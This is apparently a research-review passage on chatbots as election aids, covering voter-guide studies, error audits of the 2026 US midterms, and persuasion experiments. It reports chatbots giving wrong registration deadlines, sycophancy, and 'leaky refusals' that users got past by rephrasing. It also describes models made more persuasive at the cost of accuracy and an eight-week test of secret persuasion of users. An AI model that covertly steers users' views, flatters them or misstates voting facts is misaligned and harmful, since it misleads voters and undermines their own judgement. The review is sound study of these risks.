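Six days after the first survey, Ash and colleagues invited everyone back, and 1,169 people took part. They answered three questions from the same pool, this time without the guide or the chatbot. The two groups scored almost exactly the same. They also explained their voting intentions equally well, according to GPT-4, which rated the explanations from 1 to 10. (Two people rated a sample of the explanations too, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's.)

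BallotBot gave people an advantage only while they had it open. That may be enough for filling in a ballot, because California mails one to every registered voter, who can keep a chatbot open while completing it. But a voter needs to remember something about a measure to discuss it with a neighbour or notice that an advertisement is misleading.

Participants could keep using their source between the two surveys, and about one in seven opened it at least once. BallotBot users who did so scored 9 percentage points higher on the second quiz than those who didn't. Guide users who went back to the guide did no better on the quiz, but GPT-4 rated their explanations 0.8 points higher. This pattern might suggest, but does not establish, that chatbots teach facts while reading teaches people to reason.

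The data don't support that conclusion, because participants chose whether to go back. Those who returned to BallotBot were older than the other BallotBot users, and only 4% of them were Republicans, compared with 18% of the rest. They were probably also more interested in the election, and may have read about it elsewhere. Ash and colleagues adjusted for traits they had measured, including scores on the first quiz, and the results barely changed. But they couldn't adjust for how much someone cared about the measure that week. Going by the published margins of error, the differences between the two tools in quiz gains and in reasoning gains could also easily be due to chance.

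After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout, which was already very high in this group. It also had no clear effect on how people voted, but the study was too small to estimate this precisely. BallotBot users were about 9 percentage points more likely to vote yes on Propositions 33 and 36. With fewer than 250 voters on each proposition, the true effect could be anything from a small drop to a rise of more than 20 points. The study is therefore not evidence that a chatbot confined to an official guide leaves votes unchanged.

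### The Stanford guide and the match between voters and candidates

A second American experiment from 2024 did find effects on voting intentions. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. The researchers tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, users of the AI guide said they were more likely to vote, felt less hostile towards the other party, and chose candidates who better fitted their policy preferences. The lab's summary does not give the size of these effects.

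Unlike in the BallotBot study, users of the AI guide had a different source from the comparison group as well as a different way of reading it. Some or all of the improvement may therefore have come from Ballotpedia's content, and an ordinary Ballotpedia page might have done as well. This study also measured whether people intended to vote, whereas BallotBot's turnout results come from what people reported after election day. More people say they will vote than actually do.

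The closer match could mean either that voters judged better or that the guide influenced them. Voters may have learned where the candidates stood and dropped one they had misjudged. This would fit earlier research, cited by Atkinson and Saproza, in which less informed voters tended to support parties that matched their views less well. But voters may instead have changed their stated policy views to suit a candidate they had come to like. Or the guide may have led them to think more about policy and less about experience or honesty, because it contained more information about policy.

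It would help to know which voters switched to which candidates. Suppose a Texan wanted more money for public schools before the experiment, and switched after learning that her candidate had voted against it. She would have a reason that she could state and check. If Texans who wanted lower taxes switched in the opposite direction, information is the most likely cause. If most people moved towards the same candidate whatever their earlier views, the guide was probably steering them. Such steering would tend to worsen the match for voters on the other side, so the better average match is some evidence that voters' judgement improved. It isn't proof, because a slanted guide could also improve the average if most participants already leaned towards the side it favoured.

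Users rated the guide as accurate and unbiased, but each had only one conversation with it, which is hardly enough to detect a political lean. Their softer feelings towards the other party are harder to explain by what they learned about candidates' positions. Most people would welcome this change, but a guide that can change how voters feel about their opponents can probably change other feelings too.

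The team has since planned a trial of VoteMate, a free AI assistant from a nonprofit of the same name that answers questions about a voter's own ballot. According to *Making Democracy Doable* (Expand Democracy and Richie, 2026), VoteMate's founder, Alex Iovine, had the idea after spending more than three hours researching her choices in 2024. VoteMate (2026) announced a partnership in May that gives it direct access to Ballotpedia's data. In the announcement, Iovine said that "an AI solution is only as trustworthy as the data that powers it". Data quality does matter, but a model can also misreport good data, as BallotBot's answer about lawmakers shows.

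The Stanford team plans to compare VoteMate with other tools that voters use, and separately to test its accuracy and neutrality against the most advanced general models. No results seem to be out yet, although VoteMate was already in public use before the 2026 midterm elections. Iovine and a Ballotpedia manager are on the project team, which is useful for building the tool, but someone without a stake in it should also test it.

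### Young Americans and the parties' own documents

Chatbots can also draw on the published positions of candidates and parties. Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues built the "VAA Bot", which discusses whichever issues the user cares about and explains where the parties stand on them. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) describes it as a RAG system that uses official party documents. Sevi told Macdonald (2026) that the sources also included speeches and voter guides.

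The team ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 election. Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on other issues. Their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed.

The VAA Bot's effects seem to have been nearly the reverse of those of ordinary voting advice applications (VAAs). *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a review of 22 VAA studies with more than 70,000 users, which found that the applications raised turnout and affected people's choices but added only modestly to their knowledge. One likely reason for the difference is that a VAA ends with a ranking of parties, while Sevi's team designed their chatbot to be neutral. There were also only two major parties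 to choose between, and young people who had avoided both may have had reasons that better information could not remove.

Sevi suspects that American polarisation put participants off aligning with a party, and expects that the tool might have more effect in Canada, where she plans to use it in high schools. She also says the experiments show that "issues do matter" to voters, whereas many researchers have long held that people vote for the party. Her claim seems too strong. Participants learned much more about the issues they cared about, which shows that those issues interested them, but their party preferences stayed almost unchanged, as we would expect if people vote for the party.

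The lack of change isn't a failure for a tool meant to inform. A young voter who learns both parties' positions on student debt and still likes neither has judged for herself. It is harder to say whether the knowledge lasted long enough to be useful in a later election.

### What German users wanted from a chatbot

These experiments show what people learned, but little about how they used the chatbots or why they trusted them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) examined both questions in the week before Germany's 2024 European election. The researchers gave 331 people a chatbot that first took open questions. It then went through up to ten policy statements, compared the user's answers with the positions of parties the user had picked, and ranked those parties. The researchers later interviewed ten of the users.

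This chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with written instructions and no RAG, so its account of German party platforms came from the model's training. Zhu and colleagues left RAG out because they thought it might affect how truthful or biased people took LLMs to be. Users found the chatbot easy to use and mostly agreed that they had learned something. Those without a degree were more likely than those with a master's to report learning a lot. But the study had no comparison group and did not test anyone's knowledge. And 88% of the participants had used the Wahl-O-Mat before, far above the share of German voters who use it, so existing tools already reached most of them.

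In the interviews, one user admitted to looking only at the Wahl-O-Mat's percentages. Another said that with the chatbot, "you had to think: okay, why am I actually for or against it?" A third said that the chatbot hadn't changed their opinion but had helped them sort out the parties. Some participants praised it for raising counterarguments, while others worried that it was repeating their own opinions back to them, a risk known as sycophancy.

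Nine of the ten interviewees wanted the chatbot to show its sources. A RAG system can do this fairly easily by linking to the passages it sent to the model. Without the links, users have to trust that an answer came from the guide. The further right participants placed themselves, the more likely they were to think the chatbot favoured certain parties. Zhu and colleagues did not establish whether it did, but a link to the party's own programme would at least let a suspicious user check the answer against it.

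### What the restriction adds

None of these experiments compared a source-restricted chatbot with an otherwise identical unrestricted one, so they can't show how much RAG itself contributed. Ordinary chatbots also inform people. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had 2,858 people research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and chatbots increased political knowledge as effectively as search did (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

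Accuracy also depends on the model. BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and the German chatbot on GPT-4o. By September 2026, the default consumer models tested in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the same guide. But general chatbots have improved too. In States United's *AI and Elections*, the rate of factual errors in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI fell to zero between late 2025 and early 2026, though the answers were often incomplete. As outright errors become rarer, the case for restricting sources depends more on whether voters and critics can check the answers, which is easier when the source is a 144-page guide they can read in full than when it is training data they cannot read.

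There is no reason to think better models would solve the problem of forgetting, because users have even less incentive to remember the answers when a chatbot answers every question perfectly.

### Who writes the guide

A chatbot restricted to a voter guide passes on the guide's errors and omissions. California's guide has several authors with different aims. It contains the Attorney General's summaries of the measures, an impartial analysis, and the campaigns' own arguments and rebuttals. A chatbot that mixes these together can present a campaign's claim as fact.

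One question in the BallotBot quiz asked how the minimum wage affects smaller businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The correct answer was the supporters' argument that the measure would benefit local economies by boosting spending and job creation. The opponents' claim that it would hurt small businesses by raising their costs counted as wrong. A participant could therefore score a point for political knowledge by repeating one side's argument.

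The guide is also balanced only as a whole. Someone who reads its pages on Proposition 33 sees both the supporters' and the opponents' arguments, whether or not they looked for them. But RAG fetches the passages closest to the question, so a landlord who asks how rent control could reduce the supply of housing will mostly get the opponents' case, even if the chatbot reports it accurately and cites a good source. If he asks only questions like this, he may end up with a more one-sided view than if he had skimmed the guide. A designer could reduce this risk by having the chatbot name who made each campaign argument it reports and include the other side's reply.

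Other sources have different weaknesses. Party documents are a good record of a party's promises but a poor source on which ones it has broken. Ballotpedia's own staff write its articles, and San Francisco Public Press' *Ballotpedia Strives to Earn Voters’ Trust With Comprehensive Elections Guide* reports that they take great care to stay neutral and cite their sources. They still have to decide which parts of a candidate's record to include.

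*Designing a Personal Voting Guide* proposes that citizens help write the guide through online deliberation, which would produce the key findings and the arguments for and against each measure. Users could then adapt the guide to their values, the sources they trust and the amount of detail they can tolerate. Involving citizens would make the guide less dependent on officials and campaigns. Letting users adapt it could undo some of that benefit, because a voter who picks only sources she already trusts may never see the argument that would have changed her mind.

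## General chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections

The American voters whom journalists interviewed in 2026 mostly used ChatGPT or Claude rather than a special election tool. These chatbots answer from their training data and from web searches. Several voters began by uploading their ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes some of them. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor. He asked Claude which candidates best fitted his values, narrowed the field to two, and asked how to choose strategically between them. He finished his ballot in less than half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate and checked some of the links before voting. It took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours the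 time before.

Powers used the chatbot for information, while Siebelink also let it match him with candidates and advise him on tactics. Both were pleased, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that they were well informed, since neither could easily have noticed if Claude had left out or misdescribed a candidate.

### How many people asked

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 members of its standing panel, which it recruits by random selection, from 12 to 18 October. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Suggestions on how to choose whom to vote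 for were wanted by 40%, or about 3% of all adults. These percentages come from only 427 respondents, so the 40% could be off by nearly six points either way.

More people had expected to use chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that in May, 15% of registered voters told the polling firm Change Research they were very or somewhat likely to use one to learn about candidates. Change Research recruited its 1,892 respondents through digital advertisements and text messages, then weighted them to resemble registered voters. People who answer an online advertisement are probably more comfortable with technology than most, and weighting by age or race can't fully correct for that. The two surveys also covered different populations, and Pew's respondents still had over two weeks left to ask a chatbot. The drop from 15% to 8% therefore doesn't show that half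 of those who expected to use one changed their minds.

In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 37% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, far more than seem to have done so. The survey covered 1,000 adults in March, from a panel recruited through random postal addresses, random text messages and online targeting. In caucusai's poll, voters who had not yet decided which party to support for Congress were less likely than supporters of either party to plan on using a chatbot (9%) or to seek information anywhere else.

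All these figures probably understate how many voters read AI-written election information. Google puts AI summaries above many search results, and 62% of caucusai's respondents expected to use Google to learn about candidates. People who read these summaries may not count that as using a chatbot. People can also come across politics while asking a chatbot about something else. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of US adults used chatbots to get news.

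The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a representative survey of 2,499 adults around Britain's 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had looked for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. The corresponding share of American chatbot users in Pew's survey was 15%. The British figure is more likely to be higher because the survey asked a broader question, closer to polling day, about an election that would choose a government than because people became less willing to consult chatbots, which improved a great deal between the two elections.

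### Wrong deadlines and missing links

The Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, ran the largest test of what these voters were told. The firm's researchers questioned seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. They took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions are realistic for someone typing into a search box but less so for someone having a long conversation like Siebelink's.

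Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) give interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of all answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day, so more than half of the faulty answers were probably harmless.

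Error rates differed widely between products. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Given the overall average, the other four products must have averaged about 7% if all seven answered equally often. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which is worse than giving dates that are too early because voters could miss the chance to register.

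Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed this result. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, a connection for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that Claude's answers through the API and on the website were similar when it compared them. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The objection also doesn't explain Copilot's errors.

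Spanish speakers got less help. From September, the researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For the questions about voting, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

The wording of a question also affected which sources the chatbots used. When the researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news, partisan outlets and social media all gained share. A voter who repeats an accusation from an advertisement may therefore get an answer based on weaker sources than one who asks about the candidate's record. The researchers tested only attacks on Democrats, so this part of the test can't show whether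 chatbots treat the two parties alike.

Differences in scope and timing may explain why these error rates are higher than in the States United study, which found no factual errors in early 2026. That study covered only ChatGPT and Google's AI, leaving out Claude and Copilot, which produced three quarters of the clear errors in the Dewey Square test. Its error-free second round also covered only three states. Registration deadlines and candidate lists change during an election year, so a chatbot that was right in February could be out of date by October.

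Errors have become less common since early 2024, when expert testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of chatbot answers inaccurate. One of those answers, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. Researchers still find more problems when they also count omissions. In September, Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of the voting answers in a new study were incomplete or outdated.

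A voter can catch many of these mistakes if the chatbot sends her to the office that runs the election. States United collected 899 responses in two rounds to measure how often this happened. In the second round, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. ChatGPT mentioned the site 88.2% of the time when asked for the nearest polling place, because it couldn't look up the voter's precinct itself, but only 33.6% of the time on other questions, where it could produce its own answer.

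Partway through the second round, Google began to replace its summaries for election queries with bare lists of links. States United scored these lists at 0% for directing voters to official sites, because they contained no text recommending one. That score is a little harsh, since the lists had 9.6 links on average, up from 3.7, and some may well have led to official pages. But voters would have had to work out which links to trust.

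Another difficulty is that different users may get different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work on this by MIT researchers, who thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. States United tested one account with a history of election-sceptical browsing, but it collected all of that account's responses after Google switched to links, so the effect of the browsing history remains unknown.

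### The comparison with search

A 14% error rate is less alarming given that voters who give up chatbots will mostly go back to search engines, which also turn up old pages and partisan ones. The best evidence on this comes from the AI Security Institute's trials, which found that chatbots and search engines increased knowledge equally. The British participants first rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. The researchers then randomly assigned them a chatbot or a search engine to research two of the four topics. Afterwards, both groups believed the true claims more and the false ones less, especially on the topics they had researched. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

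The results are reassuring about well-known issues, but they provide little evidence about registration deadlines. Thousands of web pages explain vaccines, and most will still be correct next year. There may be only one up-to-date page with a particular county's deadline, alongside several pages from past elections. The trials were also short, took place in one country and used only a handful of models.

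NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert NPR consulted, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an internet search instead. But he said the AI tools were becoming more accurate, and added that few voters would otherwise spend hours researching candidates in a county clerk's office.

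### Refusals that gave way

Voters also asked chatbots which candidates to choose. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published on 2 November, the day before the election, reports NPR's test of Meta AI, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on five New York races, from governor to state assembly. NPR invented three voters: a Brooklyn liberal concerned about abortion rights, a Brooklyn independent concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulation.

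All five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone. Grok replied that it could not and would not say whom to vote for. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. The Dewey Square researchers call such answers "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said that any rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

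None of the chatbots gave the independent a list. Bot Mutiny's account of the test doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that abortion and guns divide the two American parties sharply, while candidates of both parties promise to bring down prices. If so, the chatbots helped the voters who needed it least, because a liberal who cares mainly about abortion rights can already mostly rely on the party label to choose, and the independent could not. But the test used only three invented voters in one state, so the result could also be an accident of the wording.

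OpenAI said the test was designed to draw out a particular answer and did not represent how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's two lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to handle such requests better. Microsoft, whose Copilot was in the Dewey Square test, said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Meta pointed to its spending on safety and security. SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not reply.

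Voters also press chatbots, which weakens OpenAI's point about ordinary use. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidates in the Georgia primary were the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by their voting records, and then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Johnson was not testing the chatbot, and he said afterwards that he "felt a bit lazy for not doing more".

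Anthropic added that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. This is a share of conversations rather than people. Someone who uses Claude for work every day might have several hundred conversations before an election and ask about the ballot in only one. The figure is therefore compatible with Pew's finding that about 3% of adults wanted help choosing.

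### What the companies say their chatbots should do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published policies for the midterms, while Microsoft and SpaceX did not. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "objective by default", including on politics, and promises on its election page to keep monitoring for bias so that responses stay politically neutral. In a long session that appears in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, that it should not tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose". This account of its rules is more specific than OpenAI's and isn't company policy, but it matches how ChatGPT then behaved.

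Anthropic wants people who ask about politics to get "comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses" that help them reach their own conclusions, and says it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with equal depth. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Gemini, like the other two chatbots, is designed to avoid political answers that could expose a bias. In NPR's test, only Gemini kept refusing to answer.

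In their statements, OpenAI and Anthropic rule out taking sides but don't say whether naming the candidates who fit a voter's stated views counts as taking sides. Anthropic's defence of Claude's lists suggests that the company thinks it does not. Voting advice applications also match voters to candidates on their stated views, but they provide a ranking without requiring the user to ask three times.

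### Refusing, comparing and recommending

A firm refusal protects voters from hidden bias and the company from accusations of partisanship, but it is hard on people like Siebelink, who face dozens of contests and have little time. A refusal that users can get around by rephrasing the question is probably worse than either a firm one or none at all, because people who accept the first answer get nothing, while those who rephrase get a list that may still be slanted.

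Refusing works best when the chatbot can send people to a better source, as it can for questions about polling places. No official site can tell a voter whom to choose, but a chatbot can point to endorsements from groups whose interests the voter already knows. When Claude declined to fill in a ballot for Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, and it found their voter guides and described each race. Taylor was using the old shortcut of following allies' advice, and Claude only made the allies easier to find.

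Comparing candidates on the voter's own criteria leaves more of the judging to the voter. Adam Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. For the Senate race, ChatGPT described Shelley Moore Capito's support for stronger border enforcement. It had found less from Rachel Fetty Anderson on immigration, and said it had avoided assigning her standard Democratic positions without evidence. This caution left Johnson with little to compare with Capito's detailed record. Velez expects chatbots to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have begun to publish material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use.

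A chatbot may leave some candidates out of its comparison. In the States United study, ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, mostly because of Arizona's large and changing field. A voter who asks for the best match can't tell if that candidate is missing. Voters can supply the ballot themselves, as Siebelink and Powers did, so that the chatbot at least starts from the full list.

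Comparing candidates also requires criteria, and some voters have none yet, while others have only one. When Chris Johnson asked for the most libertarian candidate, an honest comparison could only produce a name, so it was no different from a recommendation. The two differ when a voter has several conflicting aims, because someone then has to decide how much each one matters. Sycophancy is another risk. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that reinforce the way a voter already leans, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more".

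A recommendation saves the voter the most effort and can take account of tactics, which a table of positions leaves out. But it may depend on an assumption that the voter never sees. Taylor also wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a while looked likely to reach the two-person runoff for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Whether this was good advice depends on which of them was in danger of finishing behind Pratt. Suppose Bass had 35% of the vote, Pratt 26% and Raman 25%. Bass would be safe, and only a vote for Raman could help to keep Pratt out. If Bass's and Raman's shares were swapped, Claude's advice would have been right.

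Bass and Raman both advanced, so the advice didn't harm Taylor's aim. But a chatbot that answered "vote for whichever of the two is closer to third place", with a link to the latest polls, would have given her a reason she could check for herself. It would also have left her free to decide she preferred Raman anyway.

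## Experiments in which chatbots changed voters' minds

A conversation with a chatbot can change what a voter wants as well as what she knows. In experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, researchers told chatbots to argue for a candidate or a policy, and participants' opinions shifted within minutes. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying facts. Helpful assistants also supply facts, so it is hard to distinguish helping a voter from persuading her.

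### Dialogues about candidates in three countries

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran the *Nature* experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

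The conversations moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The effect was larger among people who initially opposed that candidate. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

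Most people who move by a few points will still vote the same way, because someone who goes from 20 to 24 still opposes the candidate, only a little less firmly. But some participants were close to the middle. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one American in 25 went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. In Canada and Poland it was about one in ten. The shift was larger still in Massachusetts, where chatbots arguing about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than ten points. Most Americans had probably already made up their minds about Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics. If that is the reason, chatbots have the most influence on ballot measures and obscure contests, where voters also need the most help.

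Lin's team looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. Chatbots that gave more facts might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also barred some of them from using facts and evidence. In one trial, this cut the persuasive effect by about half. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. Two voters who each ask a chatbot to argue for their own candidate may therefore get information of unequal quality.

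### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the much larger *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation, and varied the model, its training and its instructions to see how each affected persuasion.

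| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move the user. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the user most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government therefore wouldn't need access to the largest models to persuade people this effectively.

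The changes that increased persuasion most also led the chatbots to make more checkable claims, but reduced their accuracy. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed by 26.5 points. Such a chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (six or seven claims) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% (about one claim) in the average conversation.

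The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may just result from a model having to produce many claims quickly. If so, developers could insist on accuracy without making their chatbots much less convincing.

However, the effect of requiring a chatbot to be accurate depends on the topic. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to argue for or against conspiracy theories. Chatbots that were allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, but an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies. Few facts support a conspiracy theory, while plenty support each side of a debate about taxes. An accuracy rule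 can therefore prevent a chatbot from arguing for something false, but the chatbot can still argue for one party.

Personal information added surprisingly little to persuasiveness, given how much people worry about tailored political messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interaction with the AI either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

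Researchers repeated the basic result several times in 2026. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from those of most economists. It persuaded people in both parties, though less so if they had first read that it was biased. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, including four world debating champions. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the chatbots moved opinions about 5 points further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. All of these conversations took place in writing, which suits a system that can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds, so the debaters might have done better face to face.

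### The objection that nobody talks to chatbots like this

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade and paid people to talk to it. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside an experiment. Tadepalli argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale in the real world. However, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns have begun to experiment with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

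The best test of the objection is a field experiment from the autumn of 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot service they had built, which had web search, voice and a phone app. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

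Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, about ten times as much. In a vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

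In a separate test, both models behind the service strongly changed people's views when the conversation was about UBI from the start. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had also found models in the same family as one of the two more persuasive than those of OpenAI, Google or xAI. But in ordinary use, the chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. The views of people who did see one still moved by only about 0.09 points. A typical conversation that mentioned UBI contained 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

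This is discouraging for a company that wants to change opinions in secret, especially since users noticed. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. It is less reassuring about personal assistants that voters consult on purpose. Someone who uploads her ballot and asks about 15 contests has raised the subject herself and may read several pages about it. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and that their views are usually the hardest to change. That seems right for views about presidential candidates, but even an engaged voter may have no opinion about the candidates for a county's public finance officer.

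Timing matters too. Among people who had an opening for a conversation about UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, actually receiving the argument had an estimated effect about two-fifths as large as that of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal, because users' own behaviour determined who was in the group. But if a chatbot's influence does fade within days, it will be greatest on voters who ask for help while filling in their ballots.

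Payment is probably the weaker part of the objection. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. The instruction to persuade matters more, because most assistants are not given one. Opinions still changed in two experiments without such an instruction.

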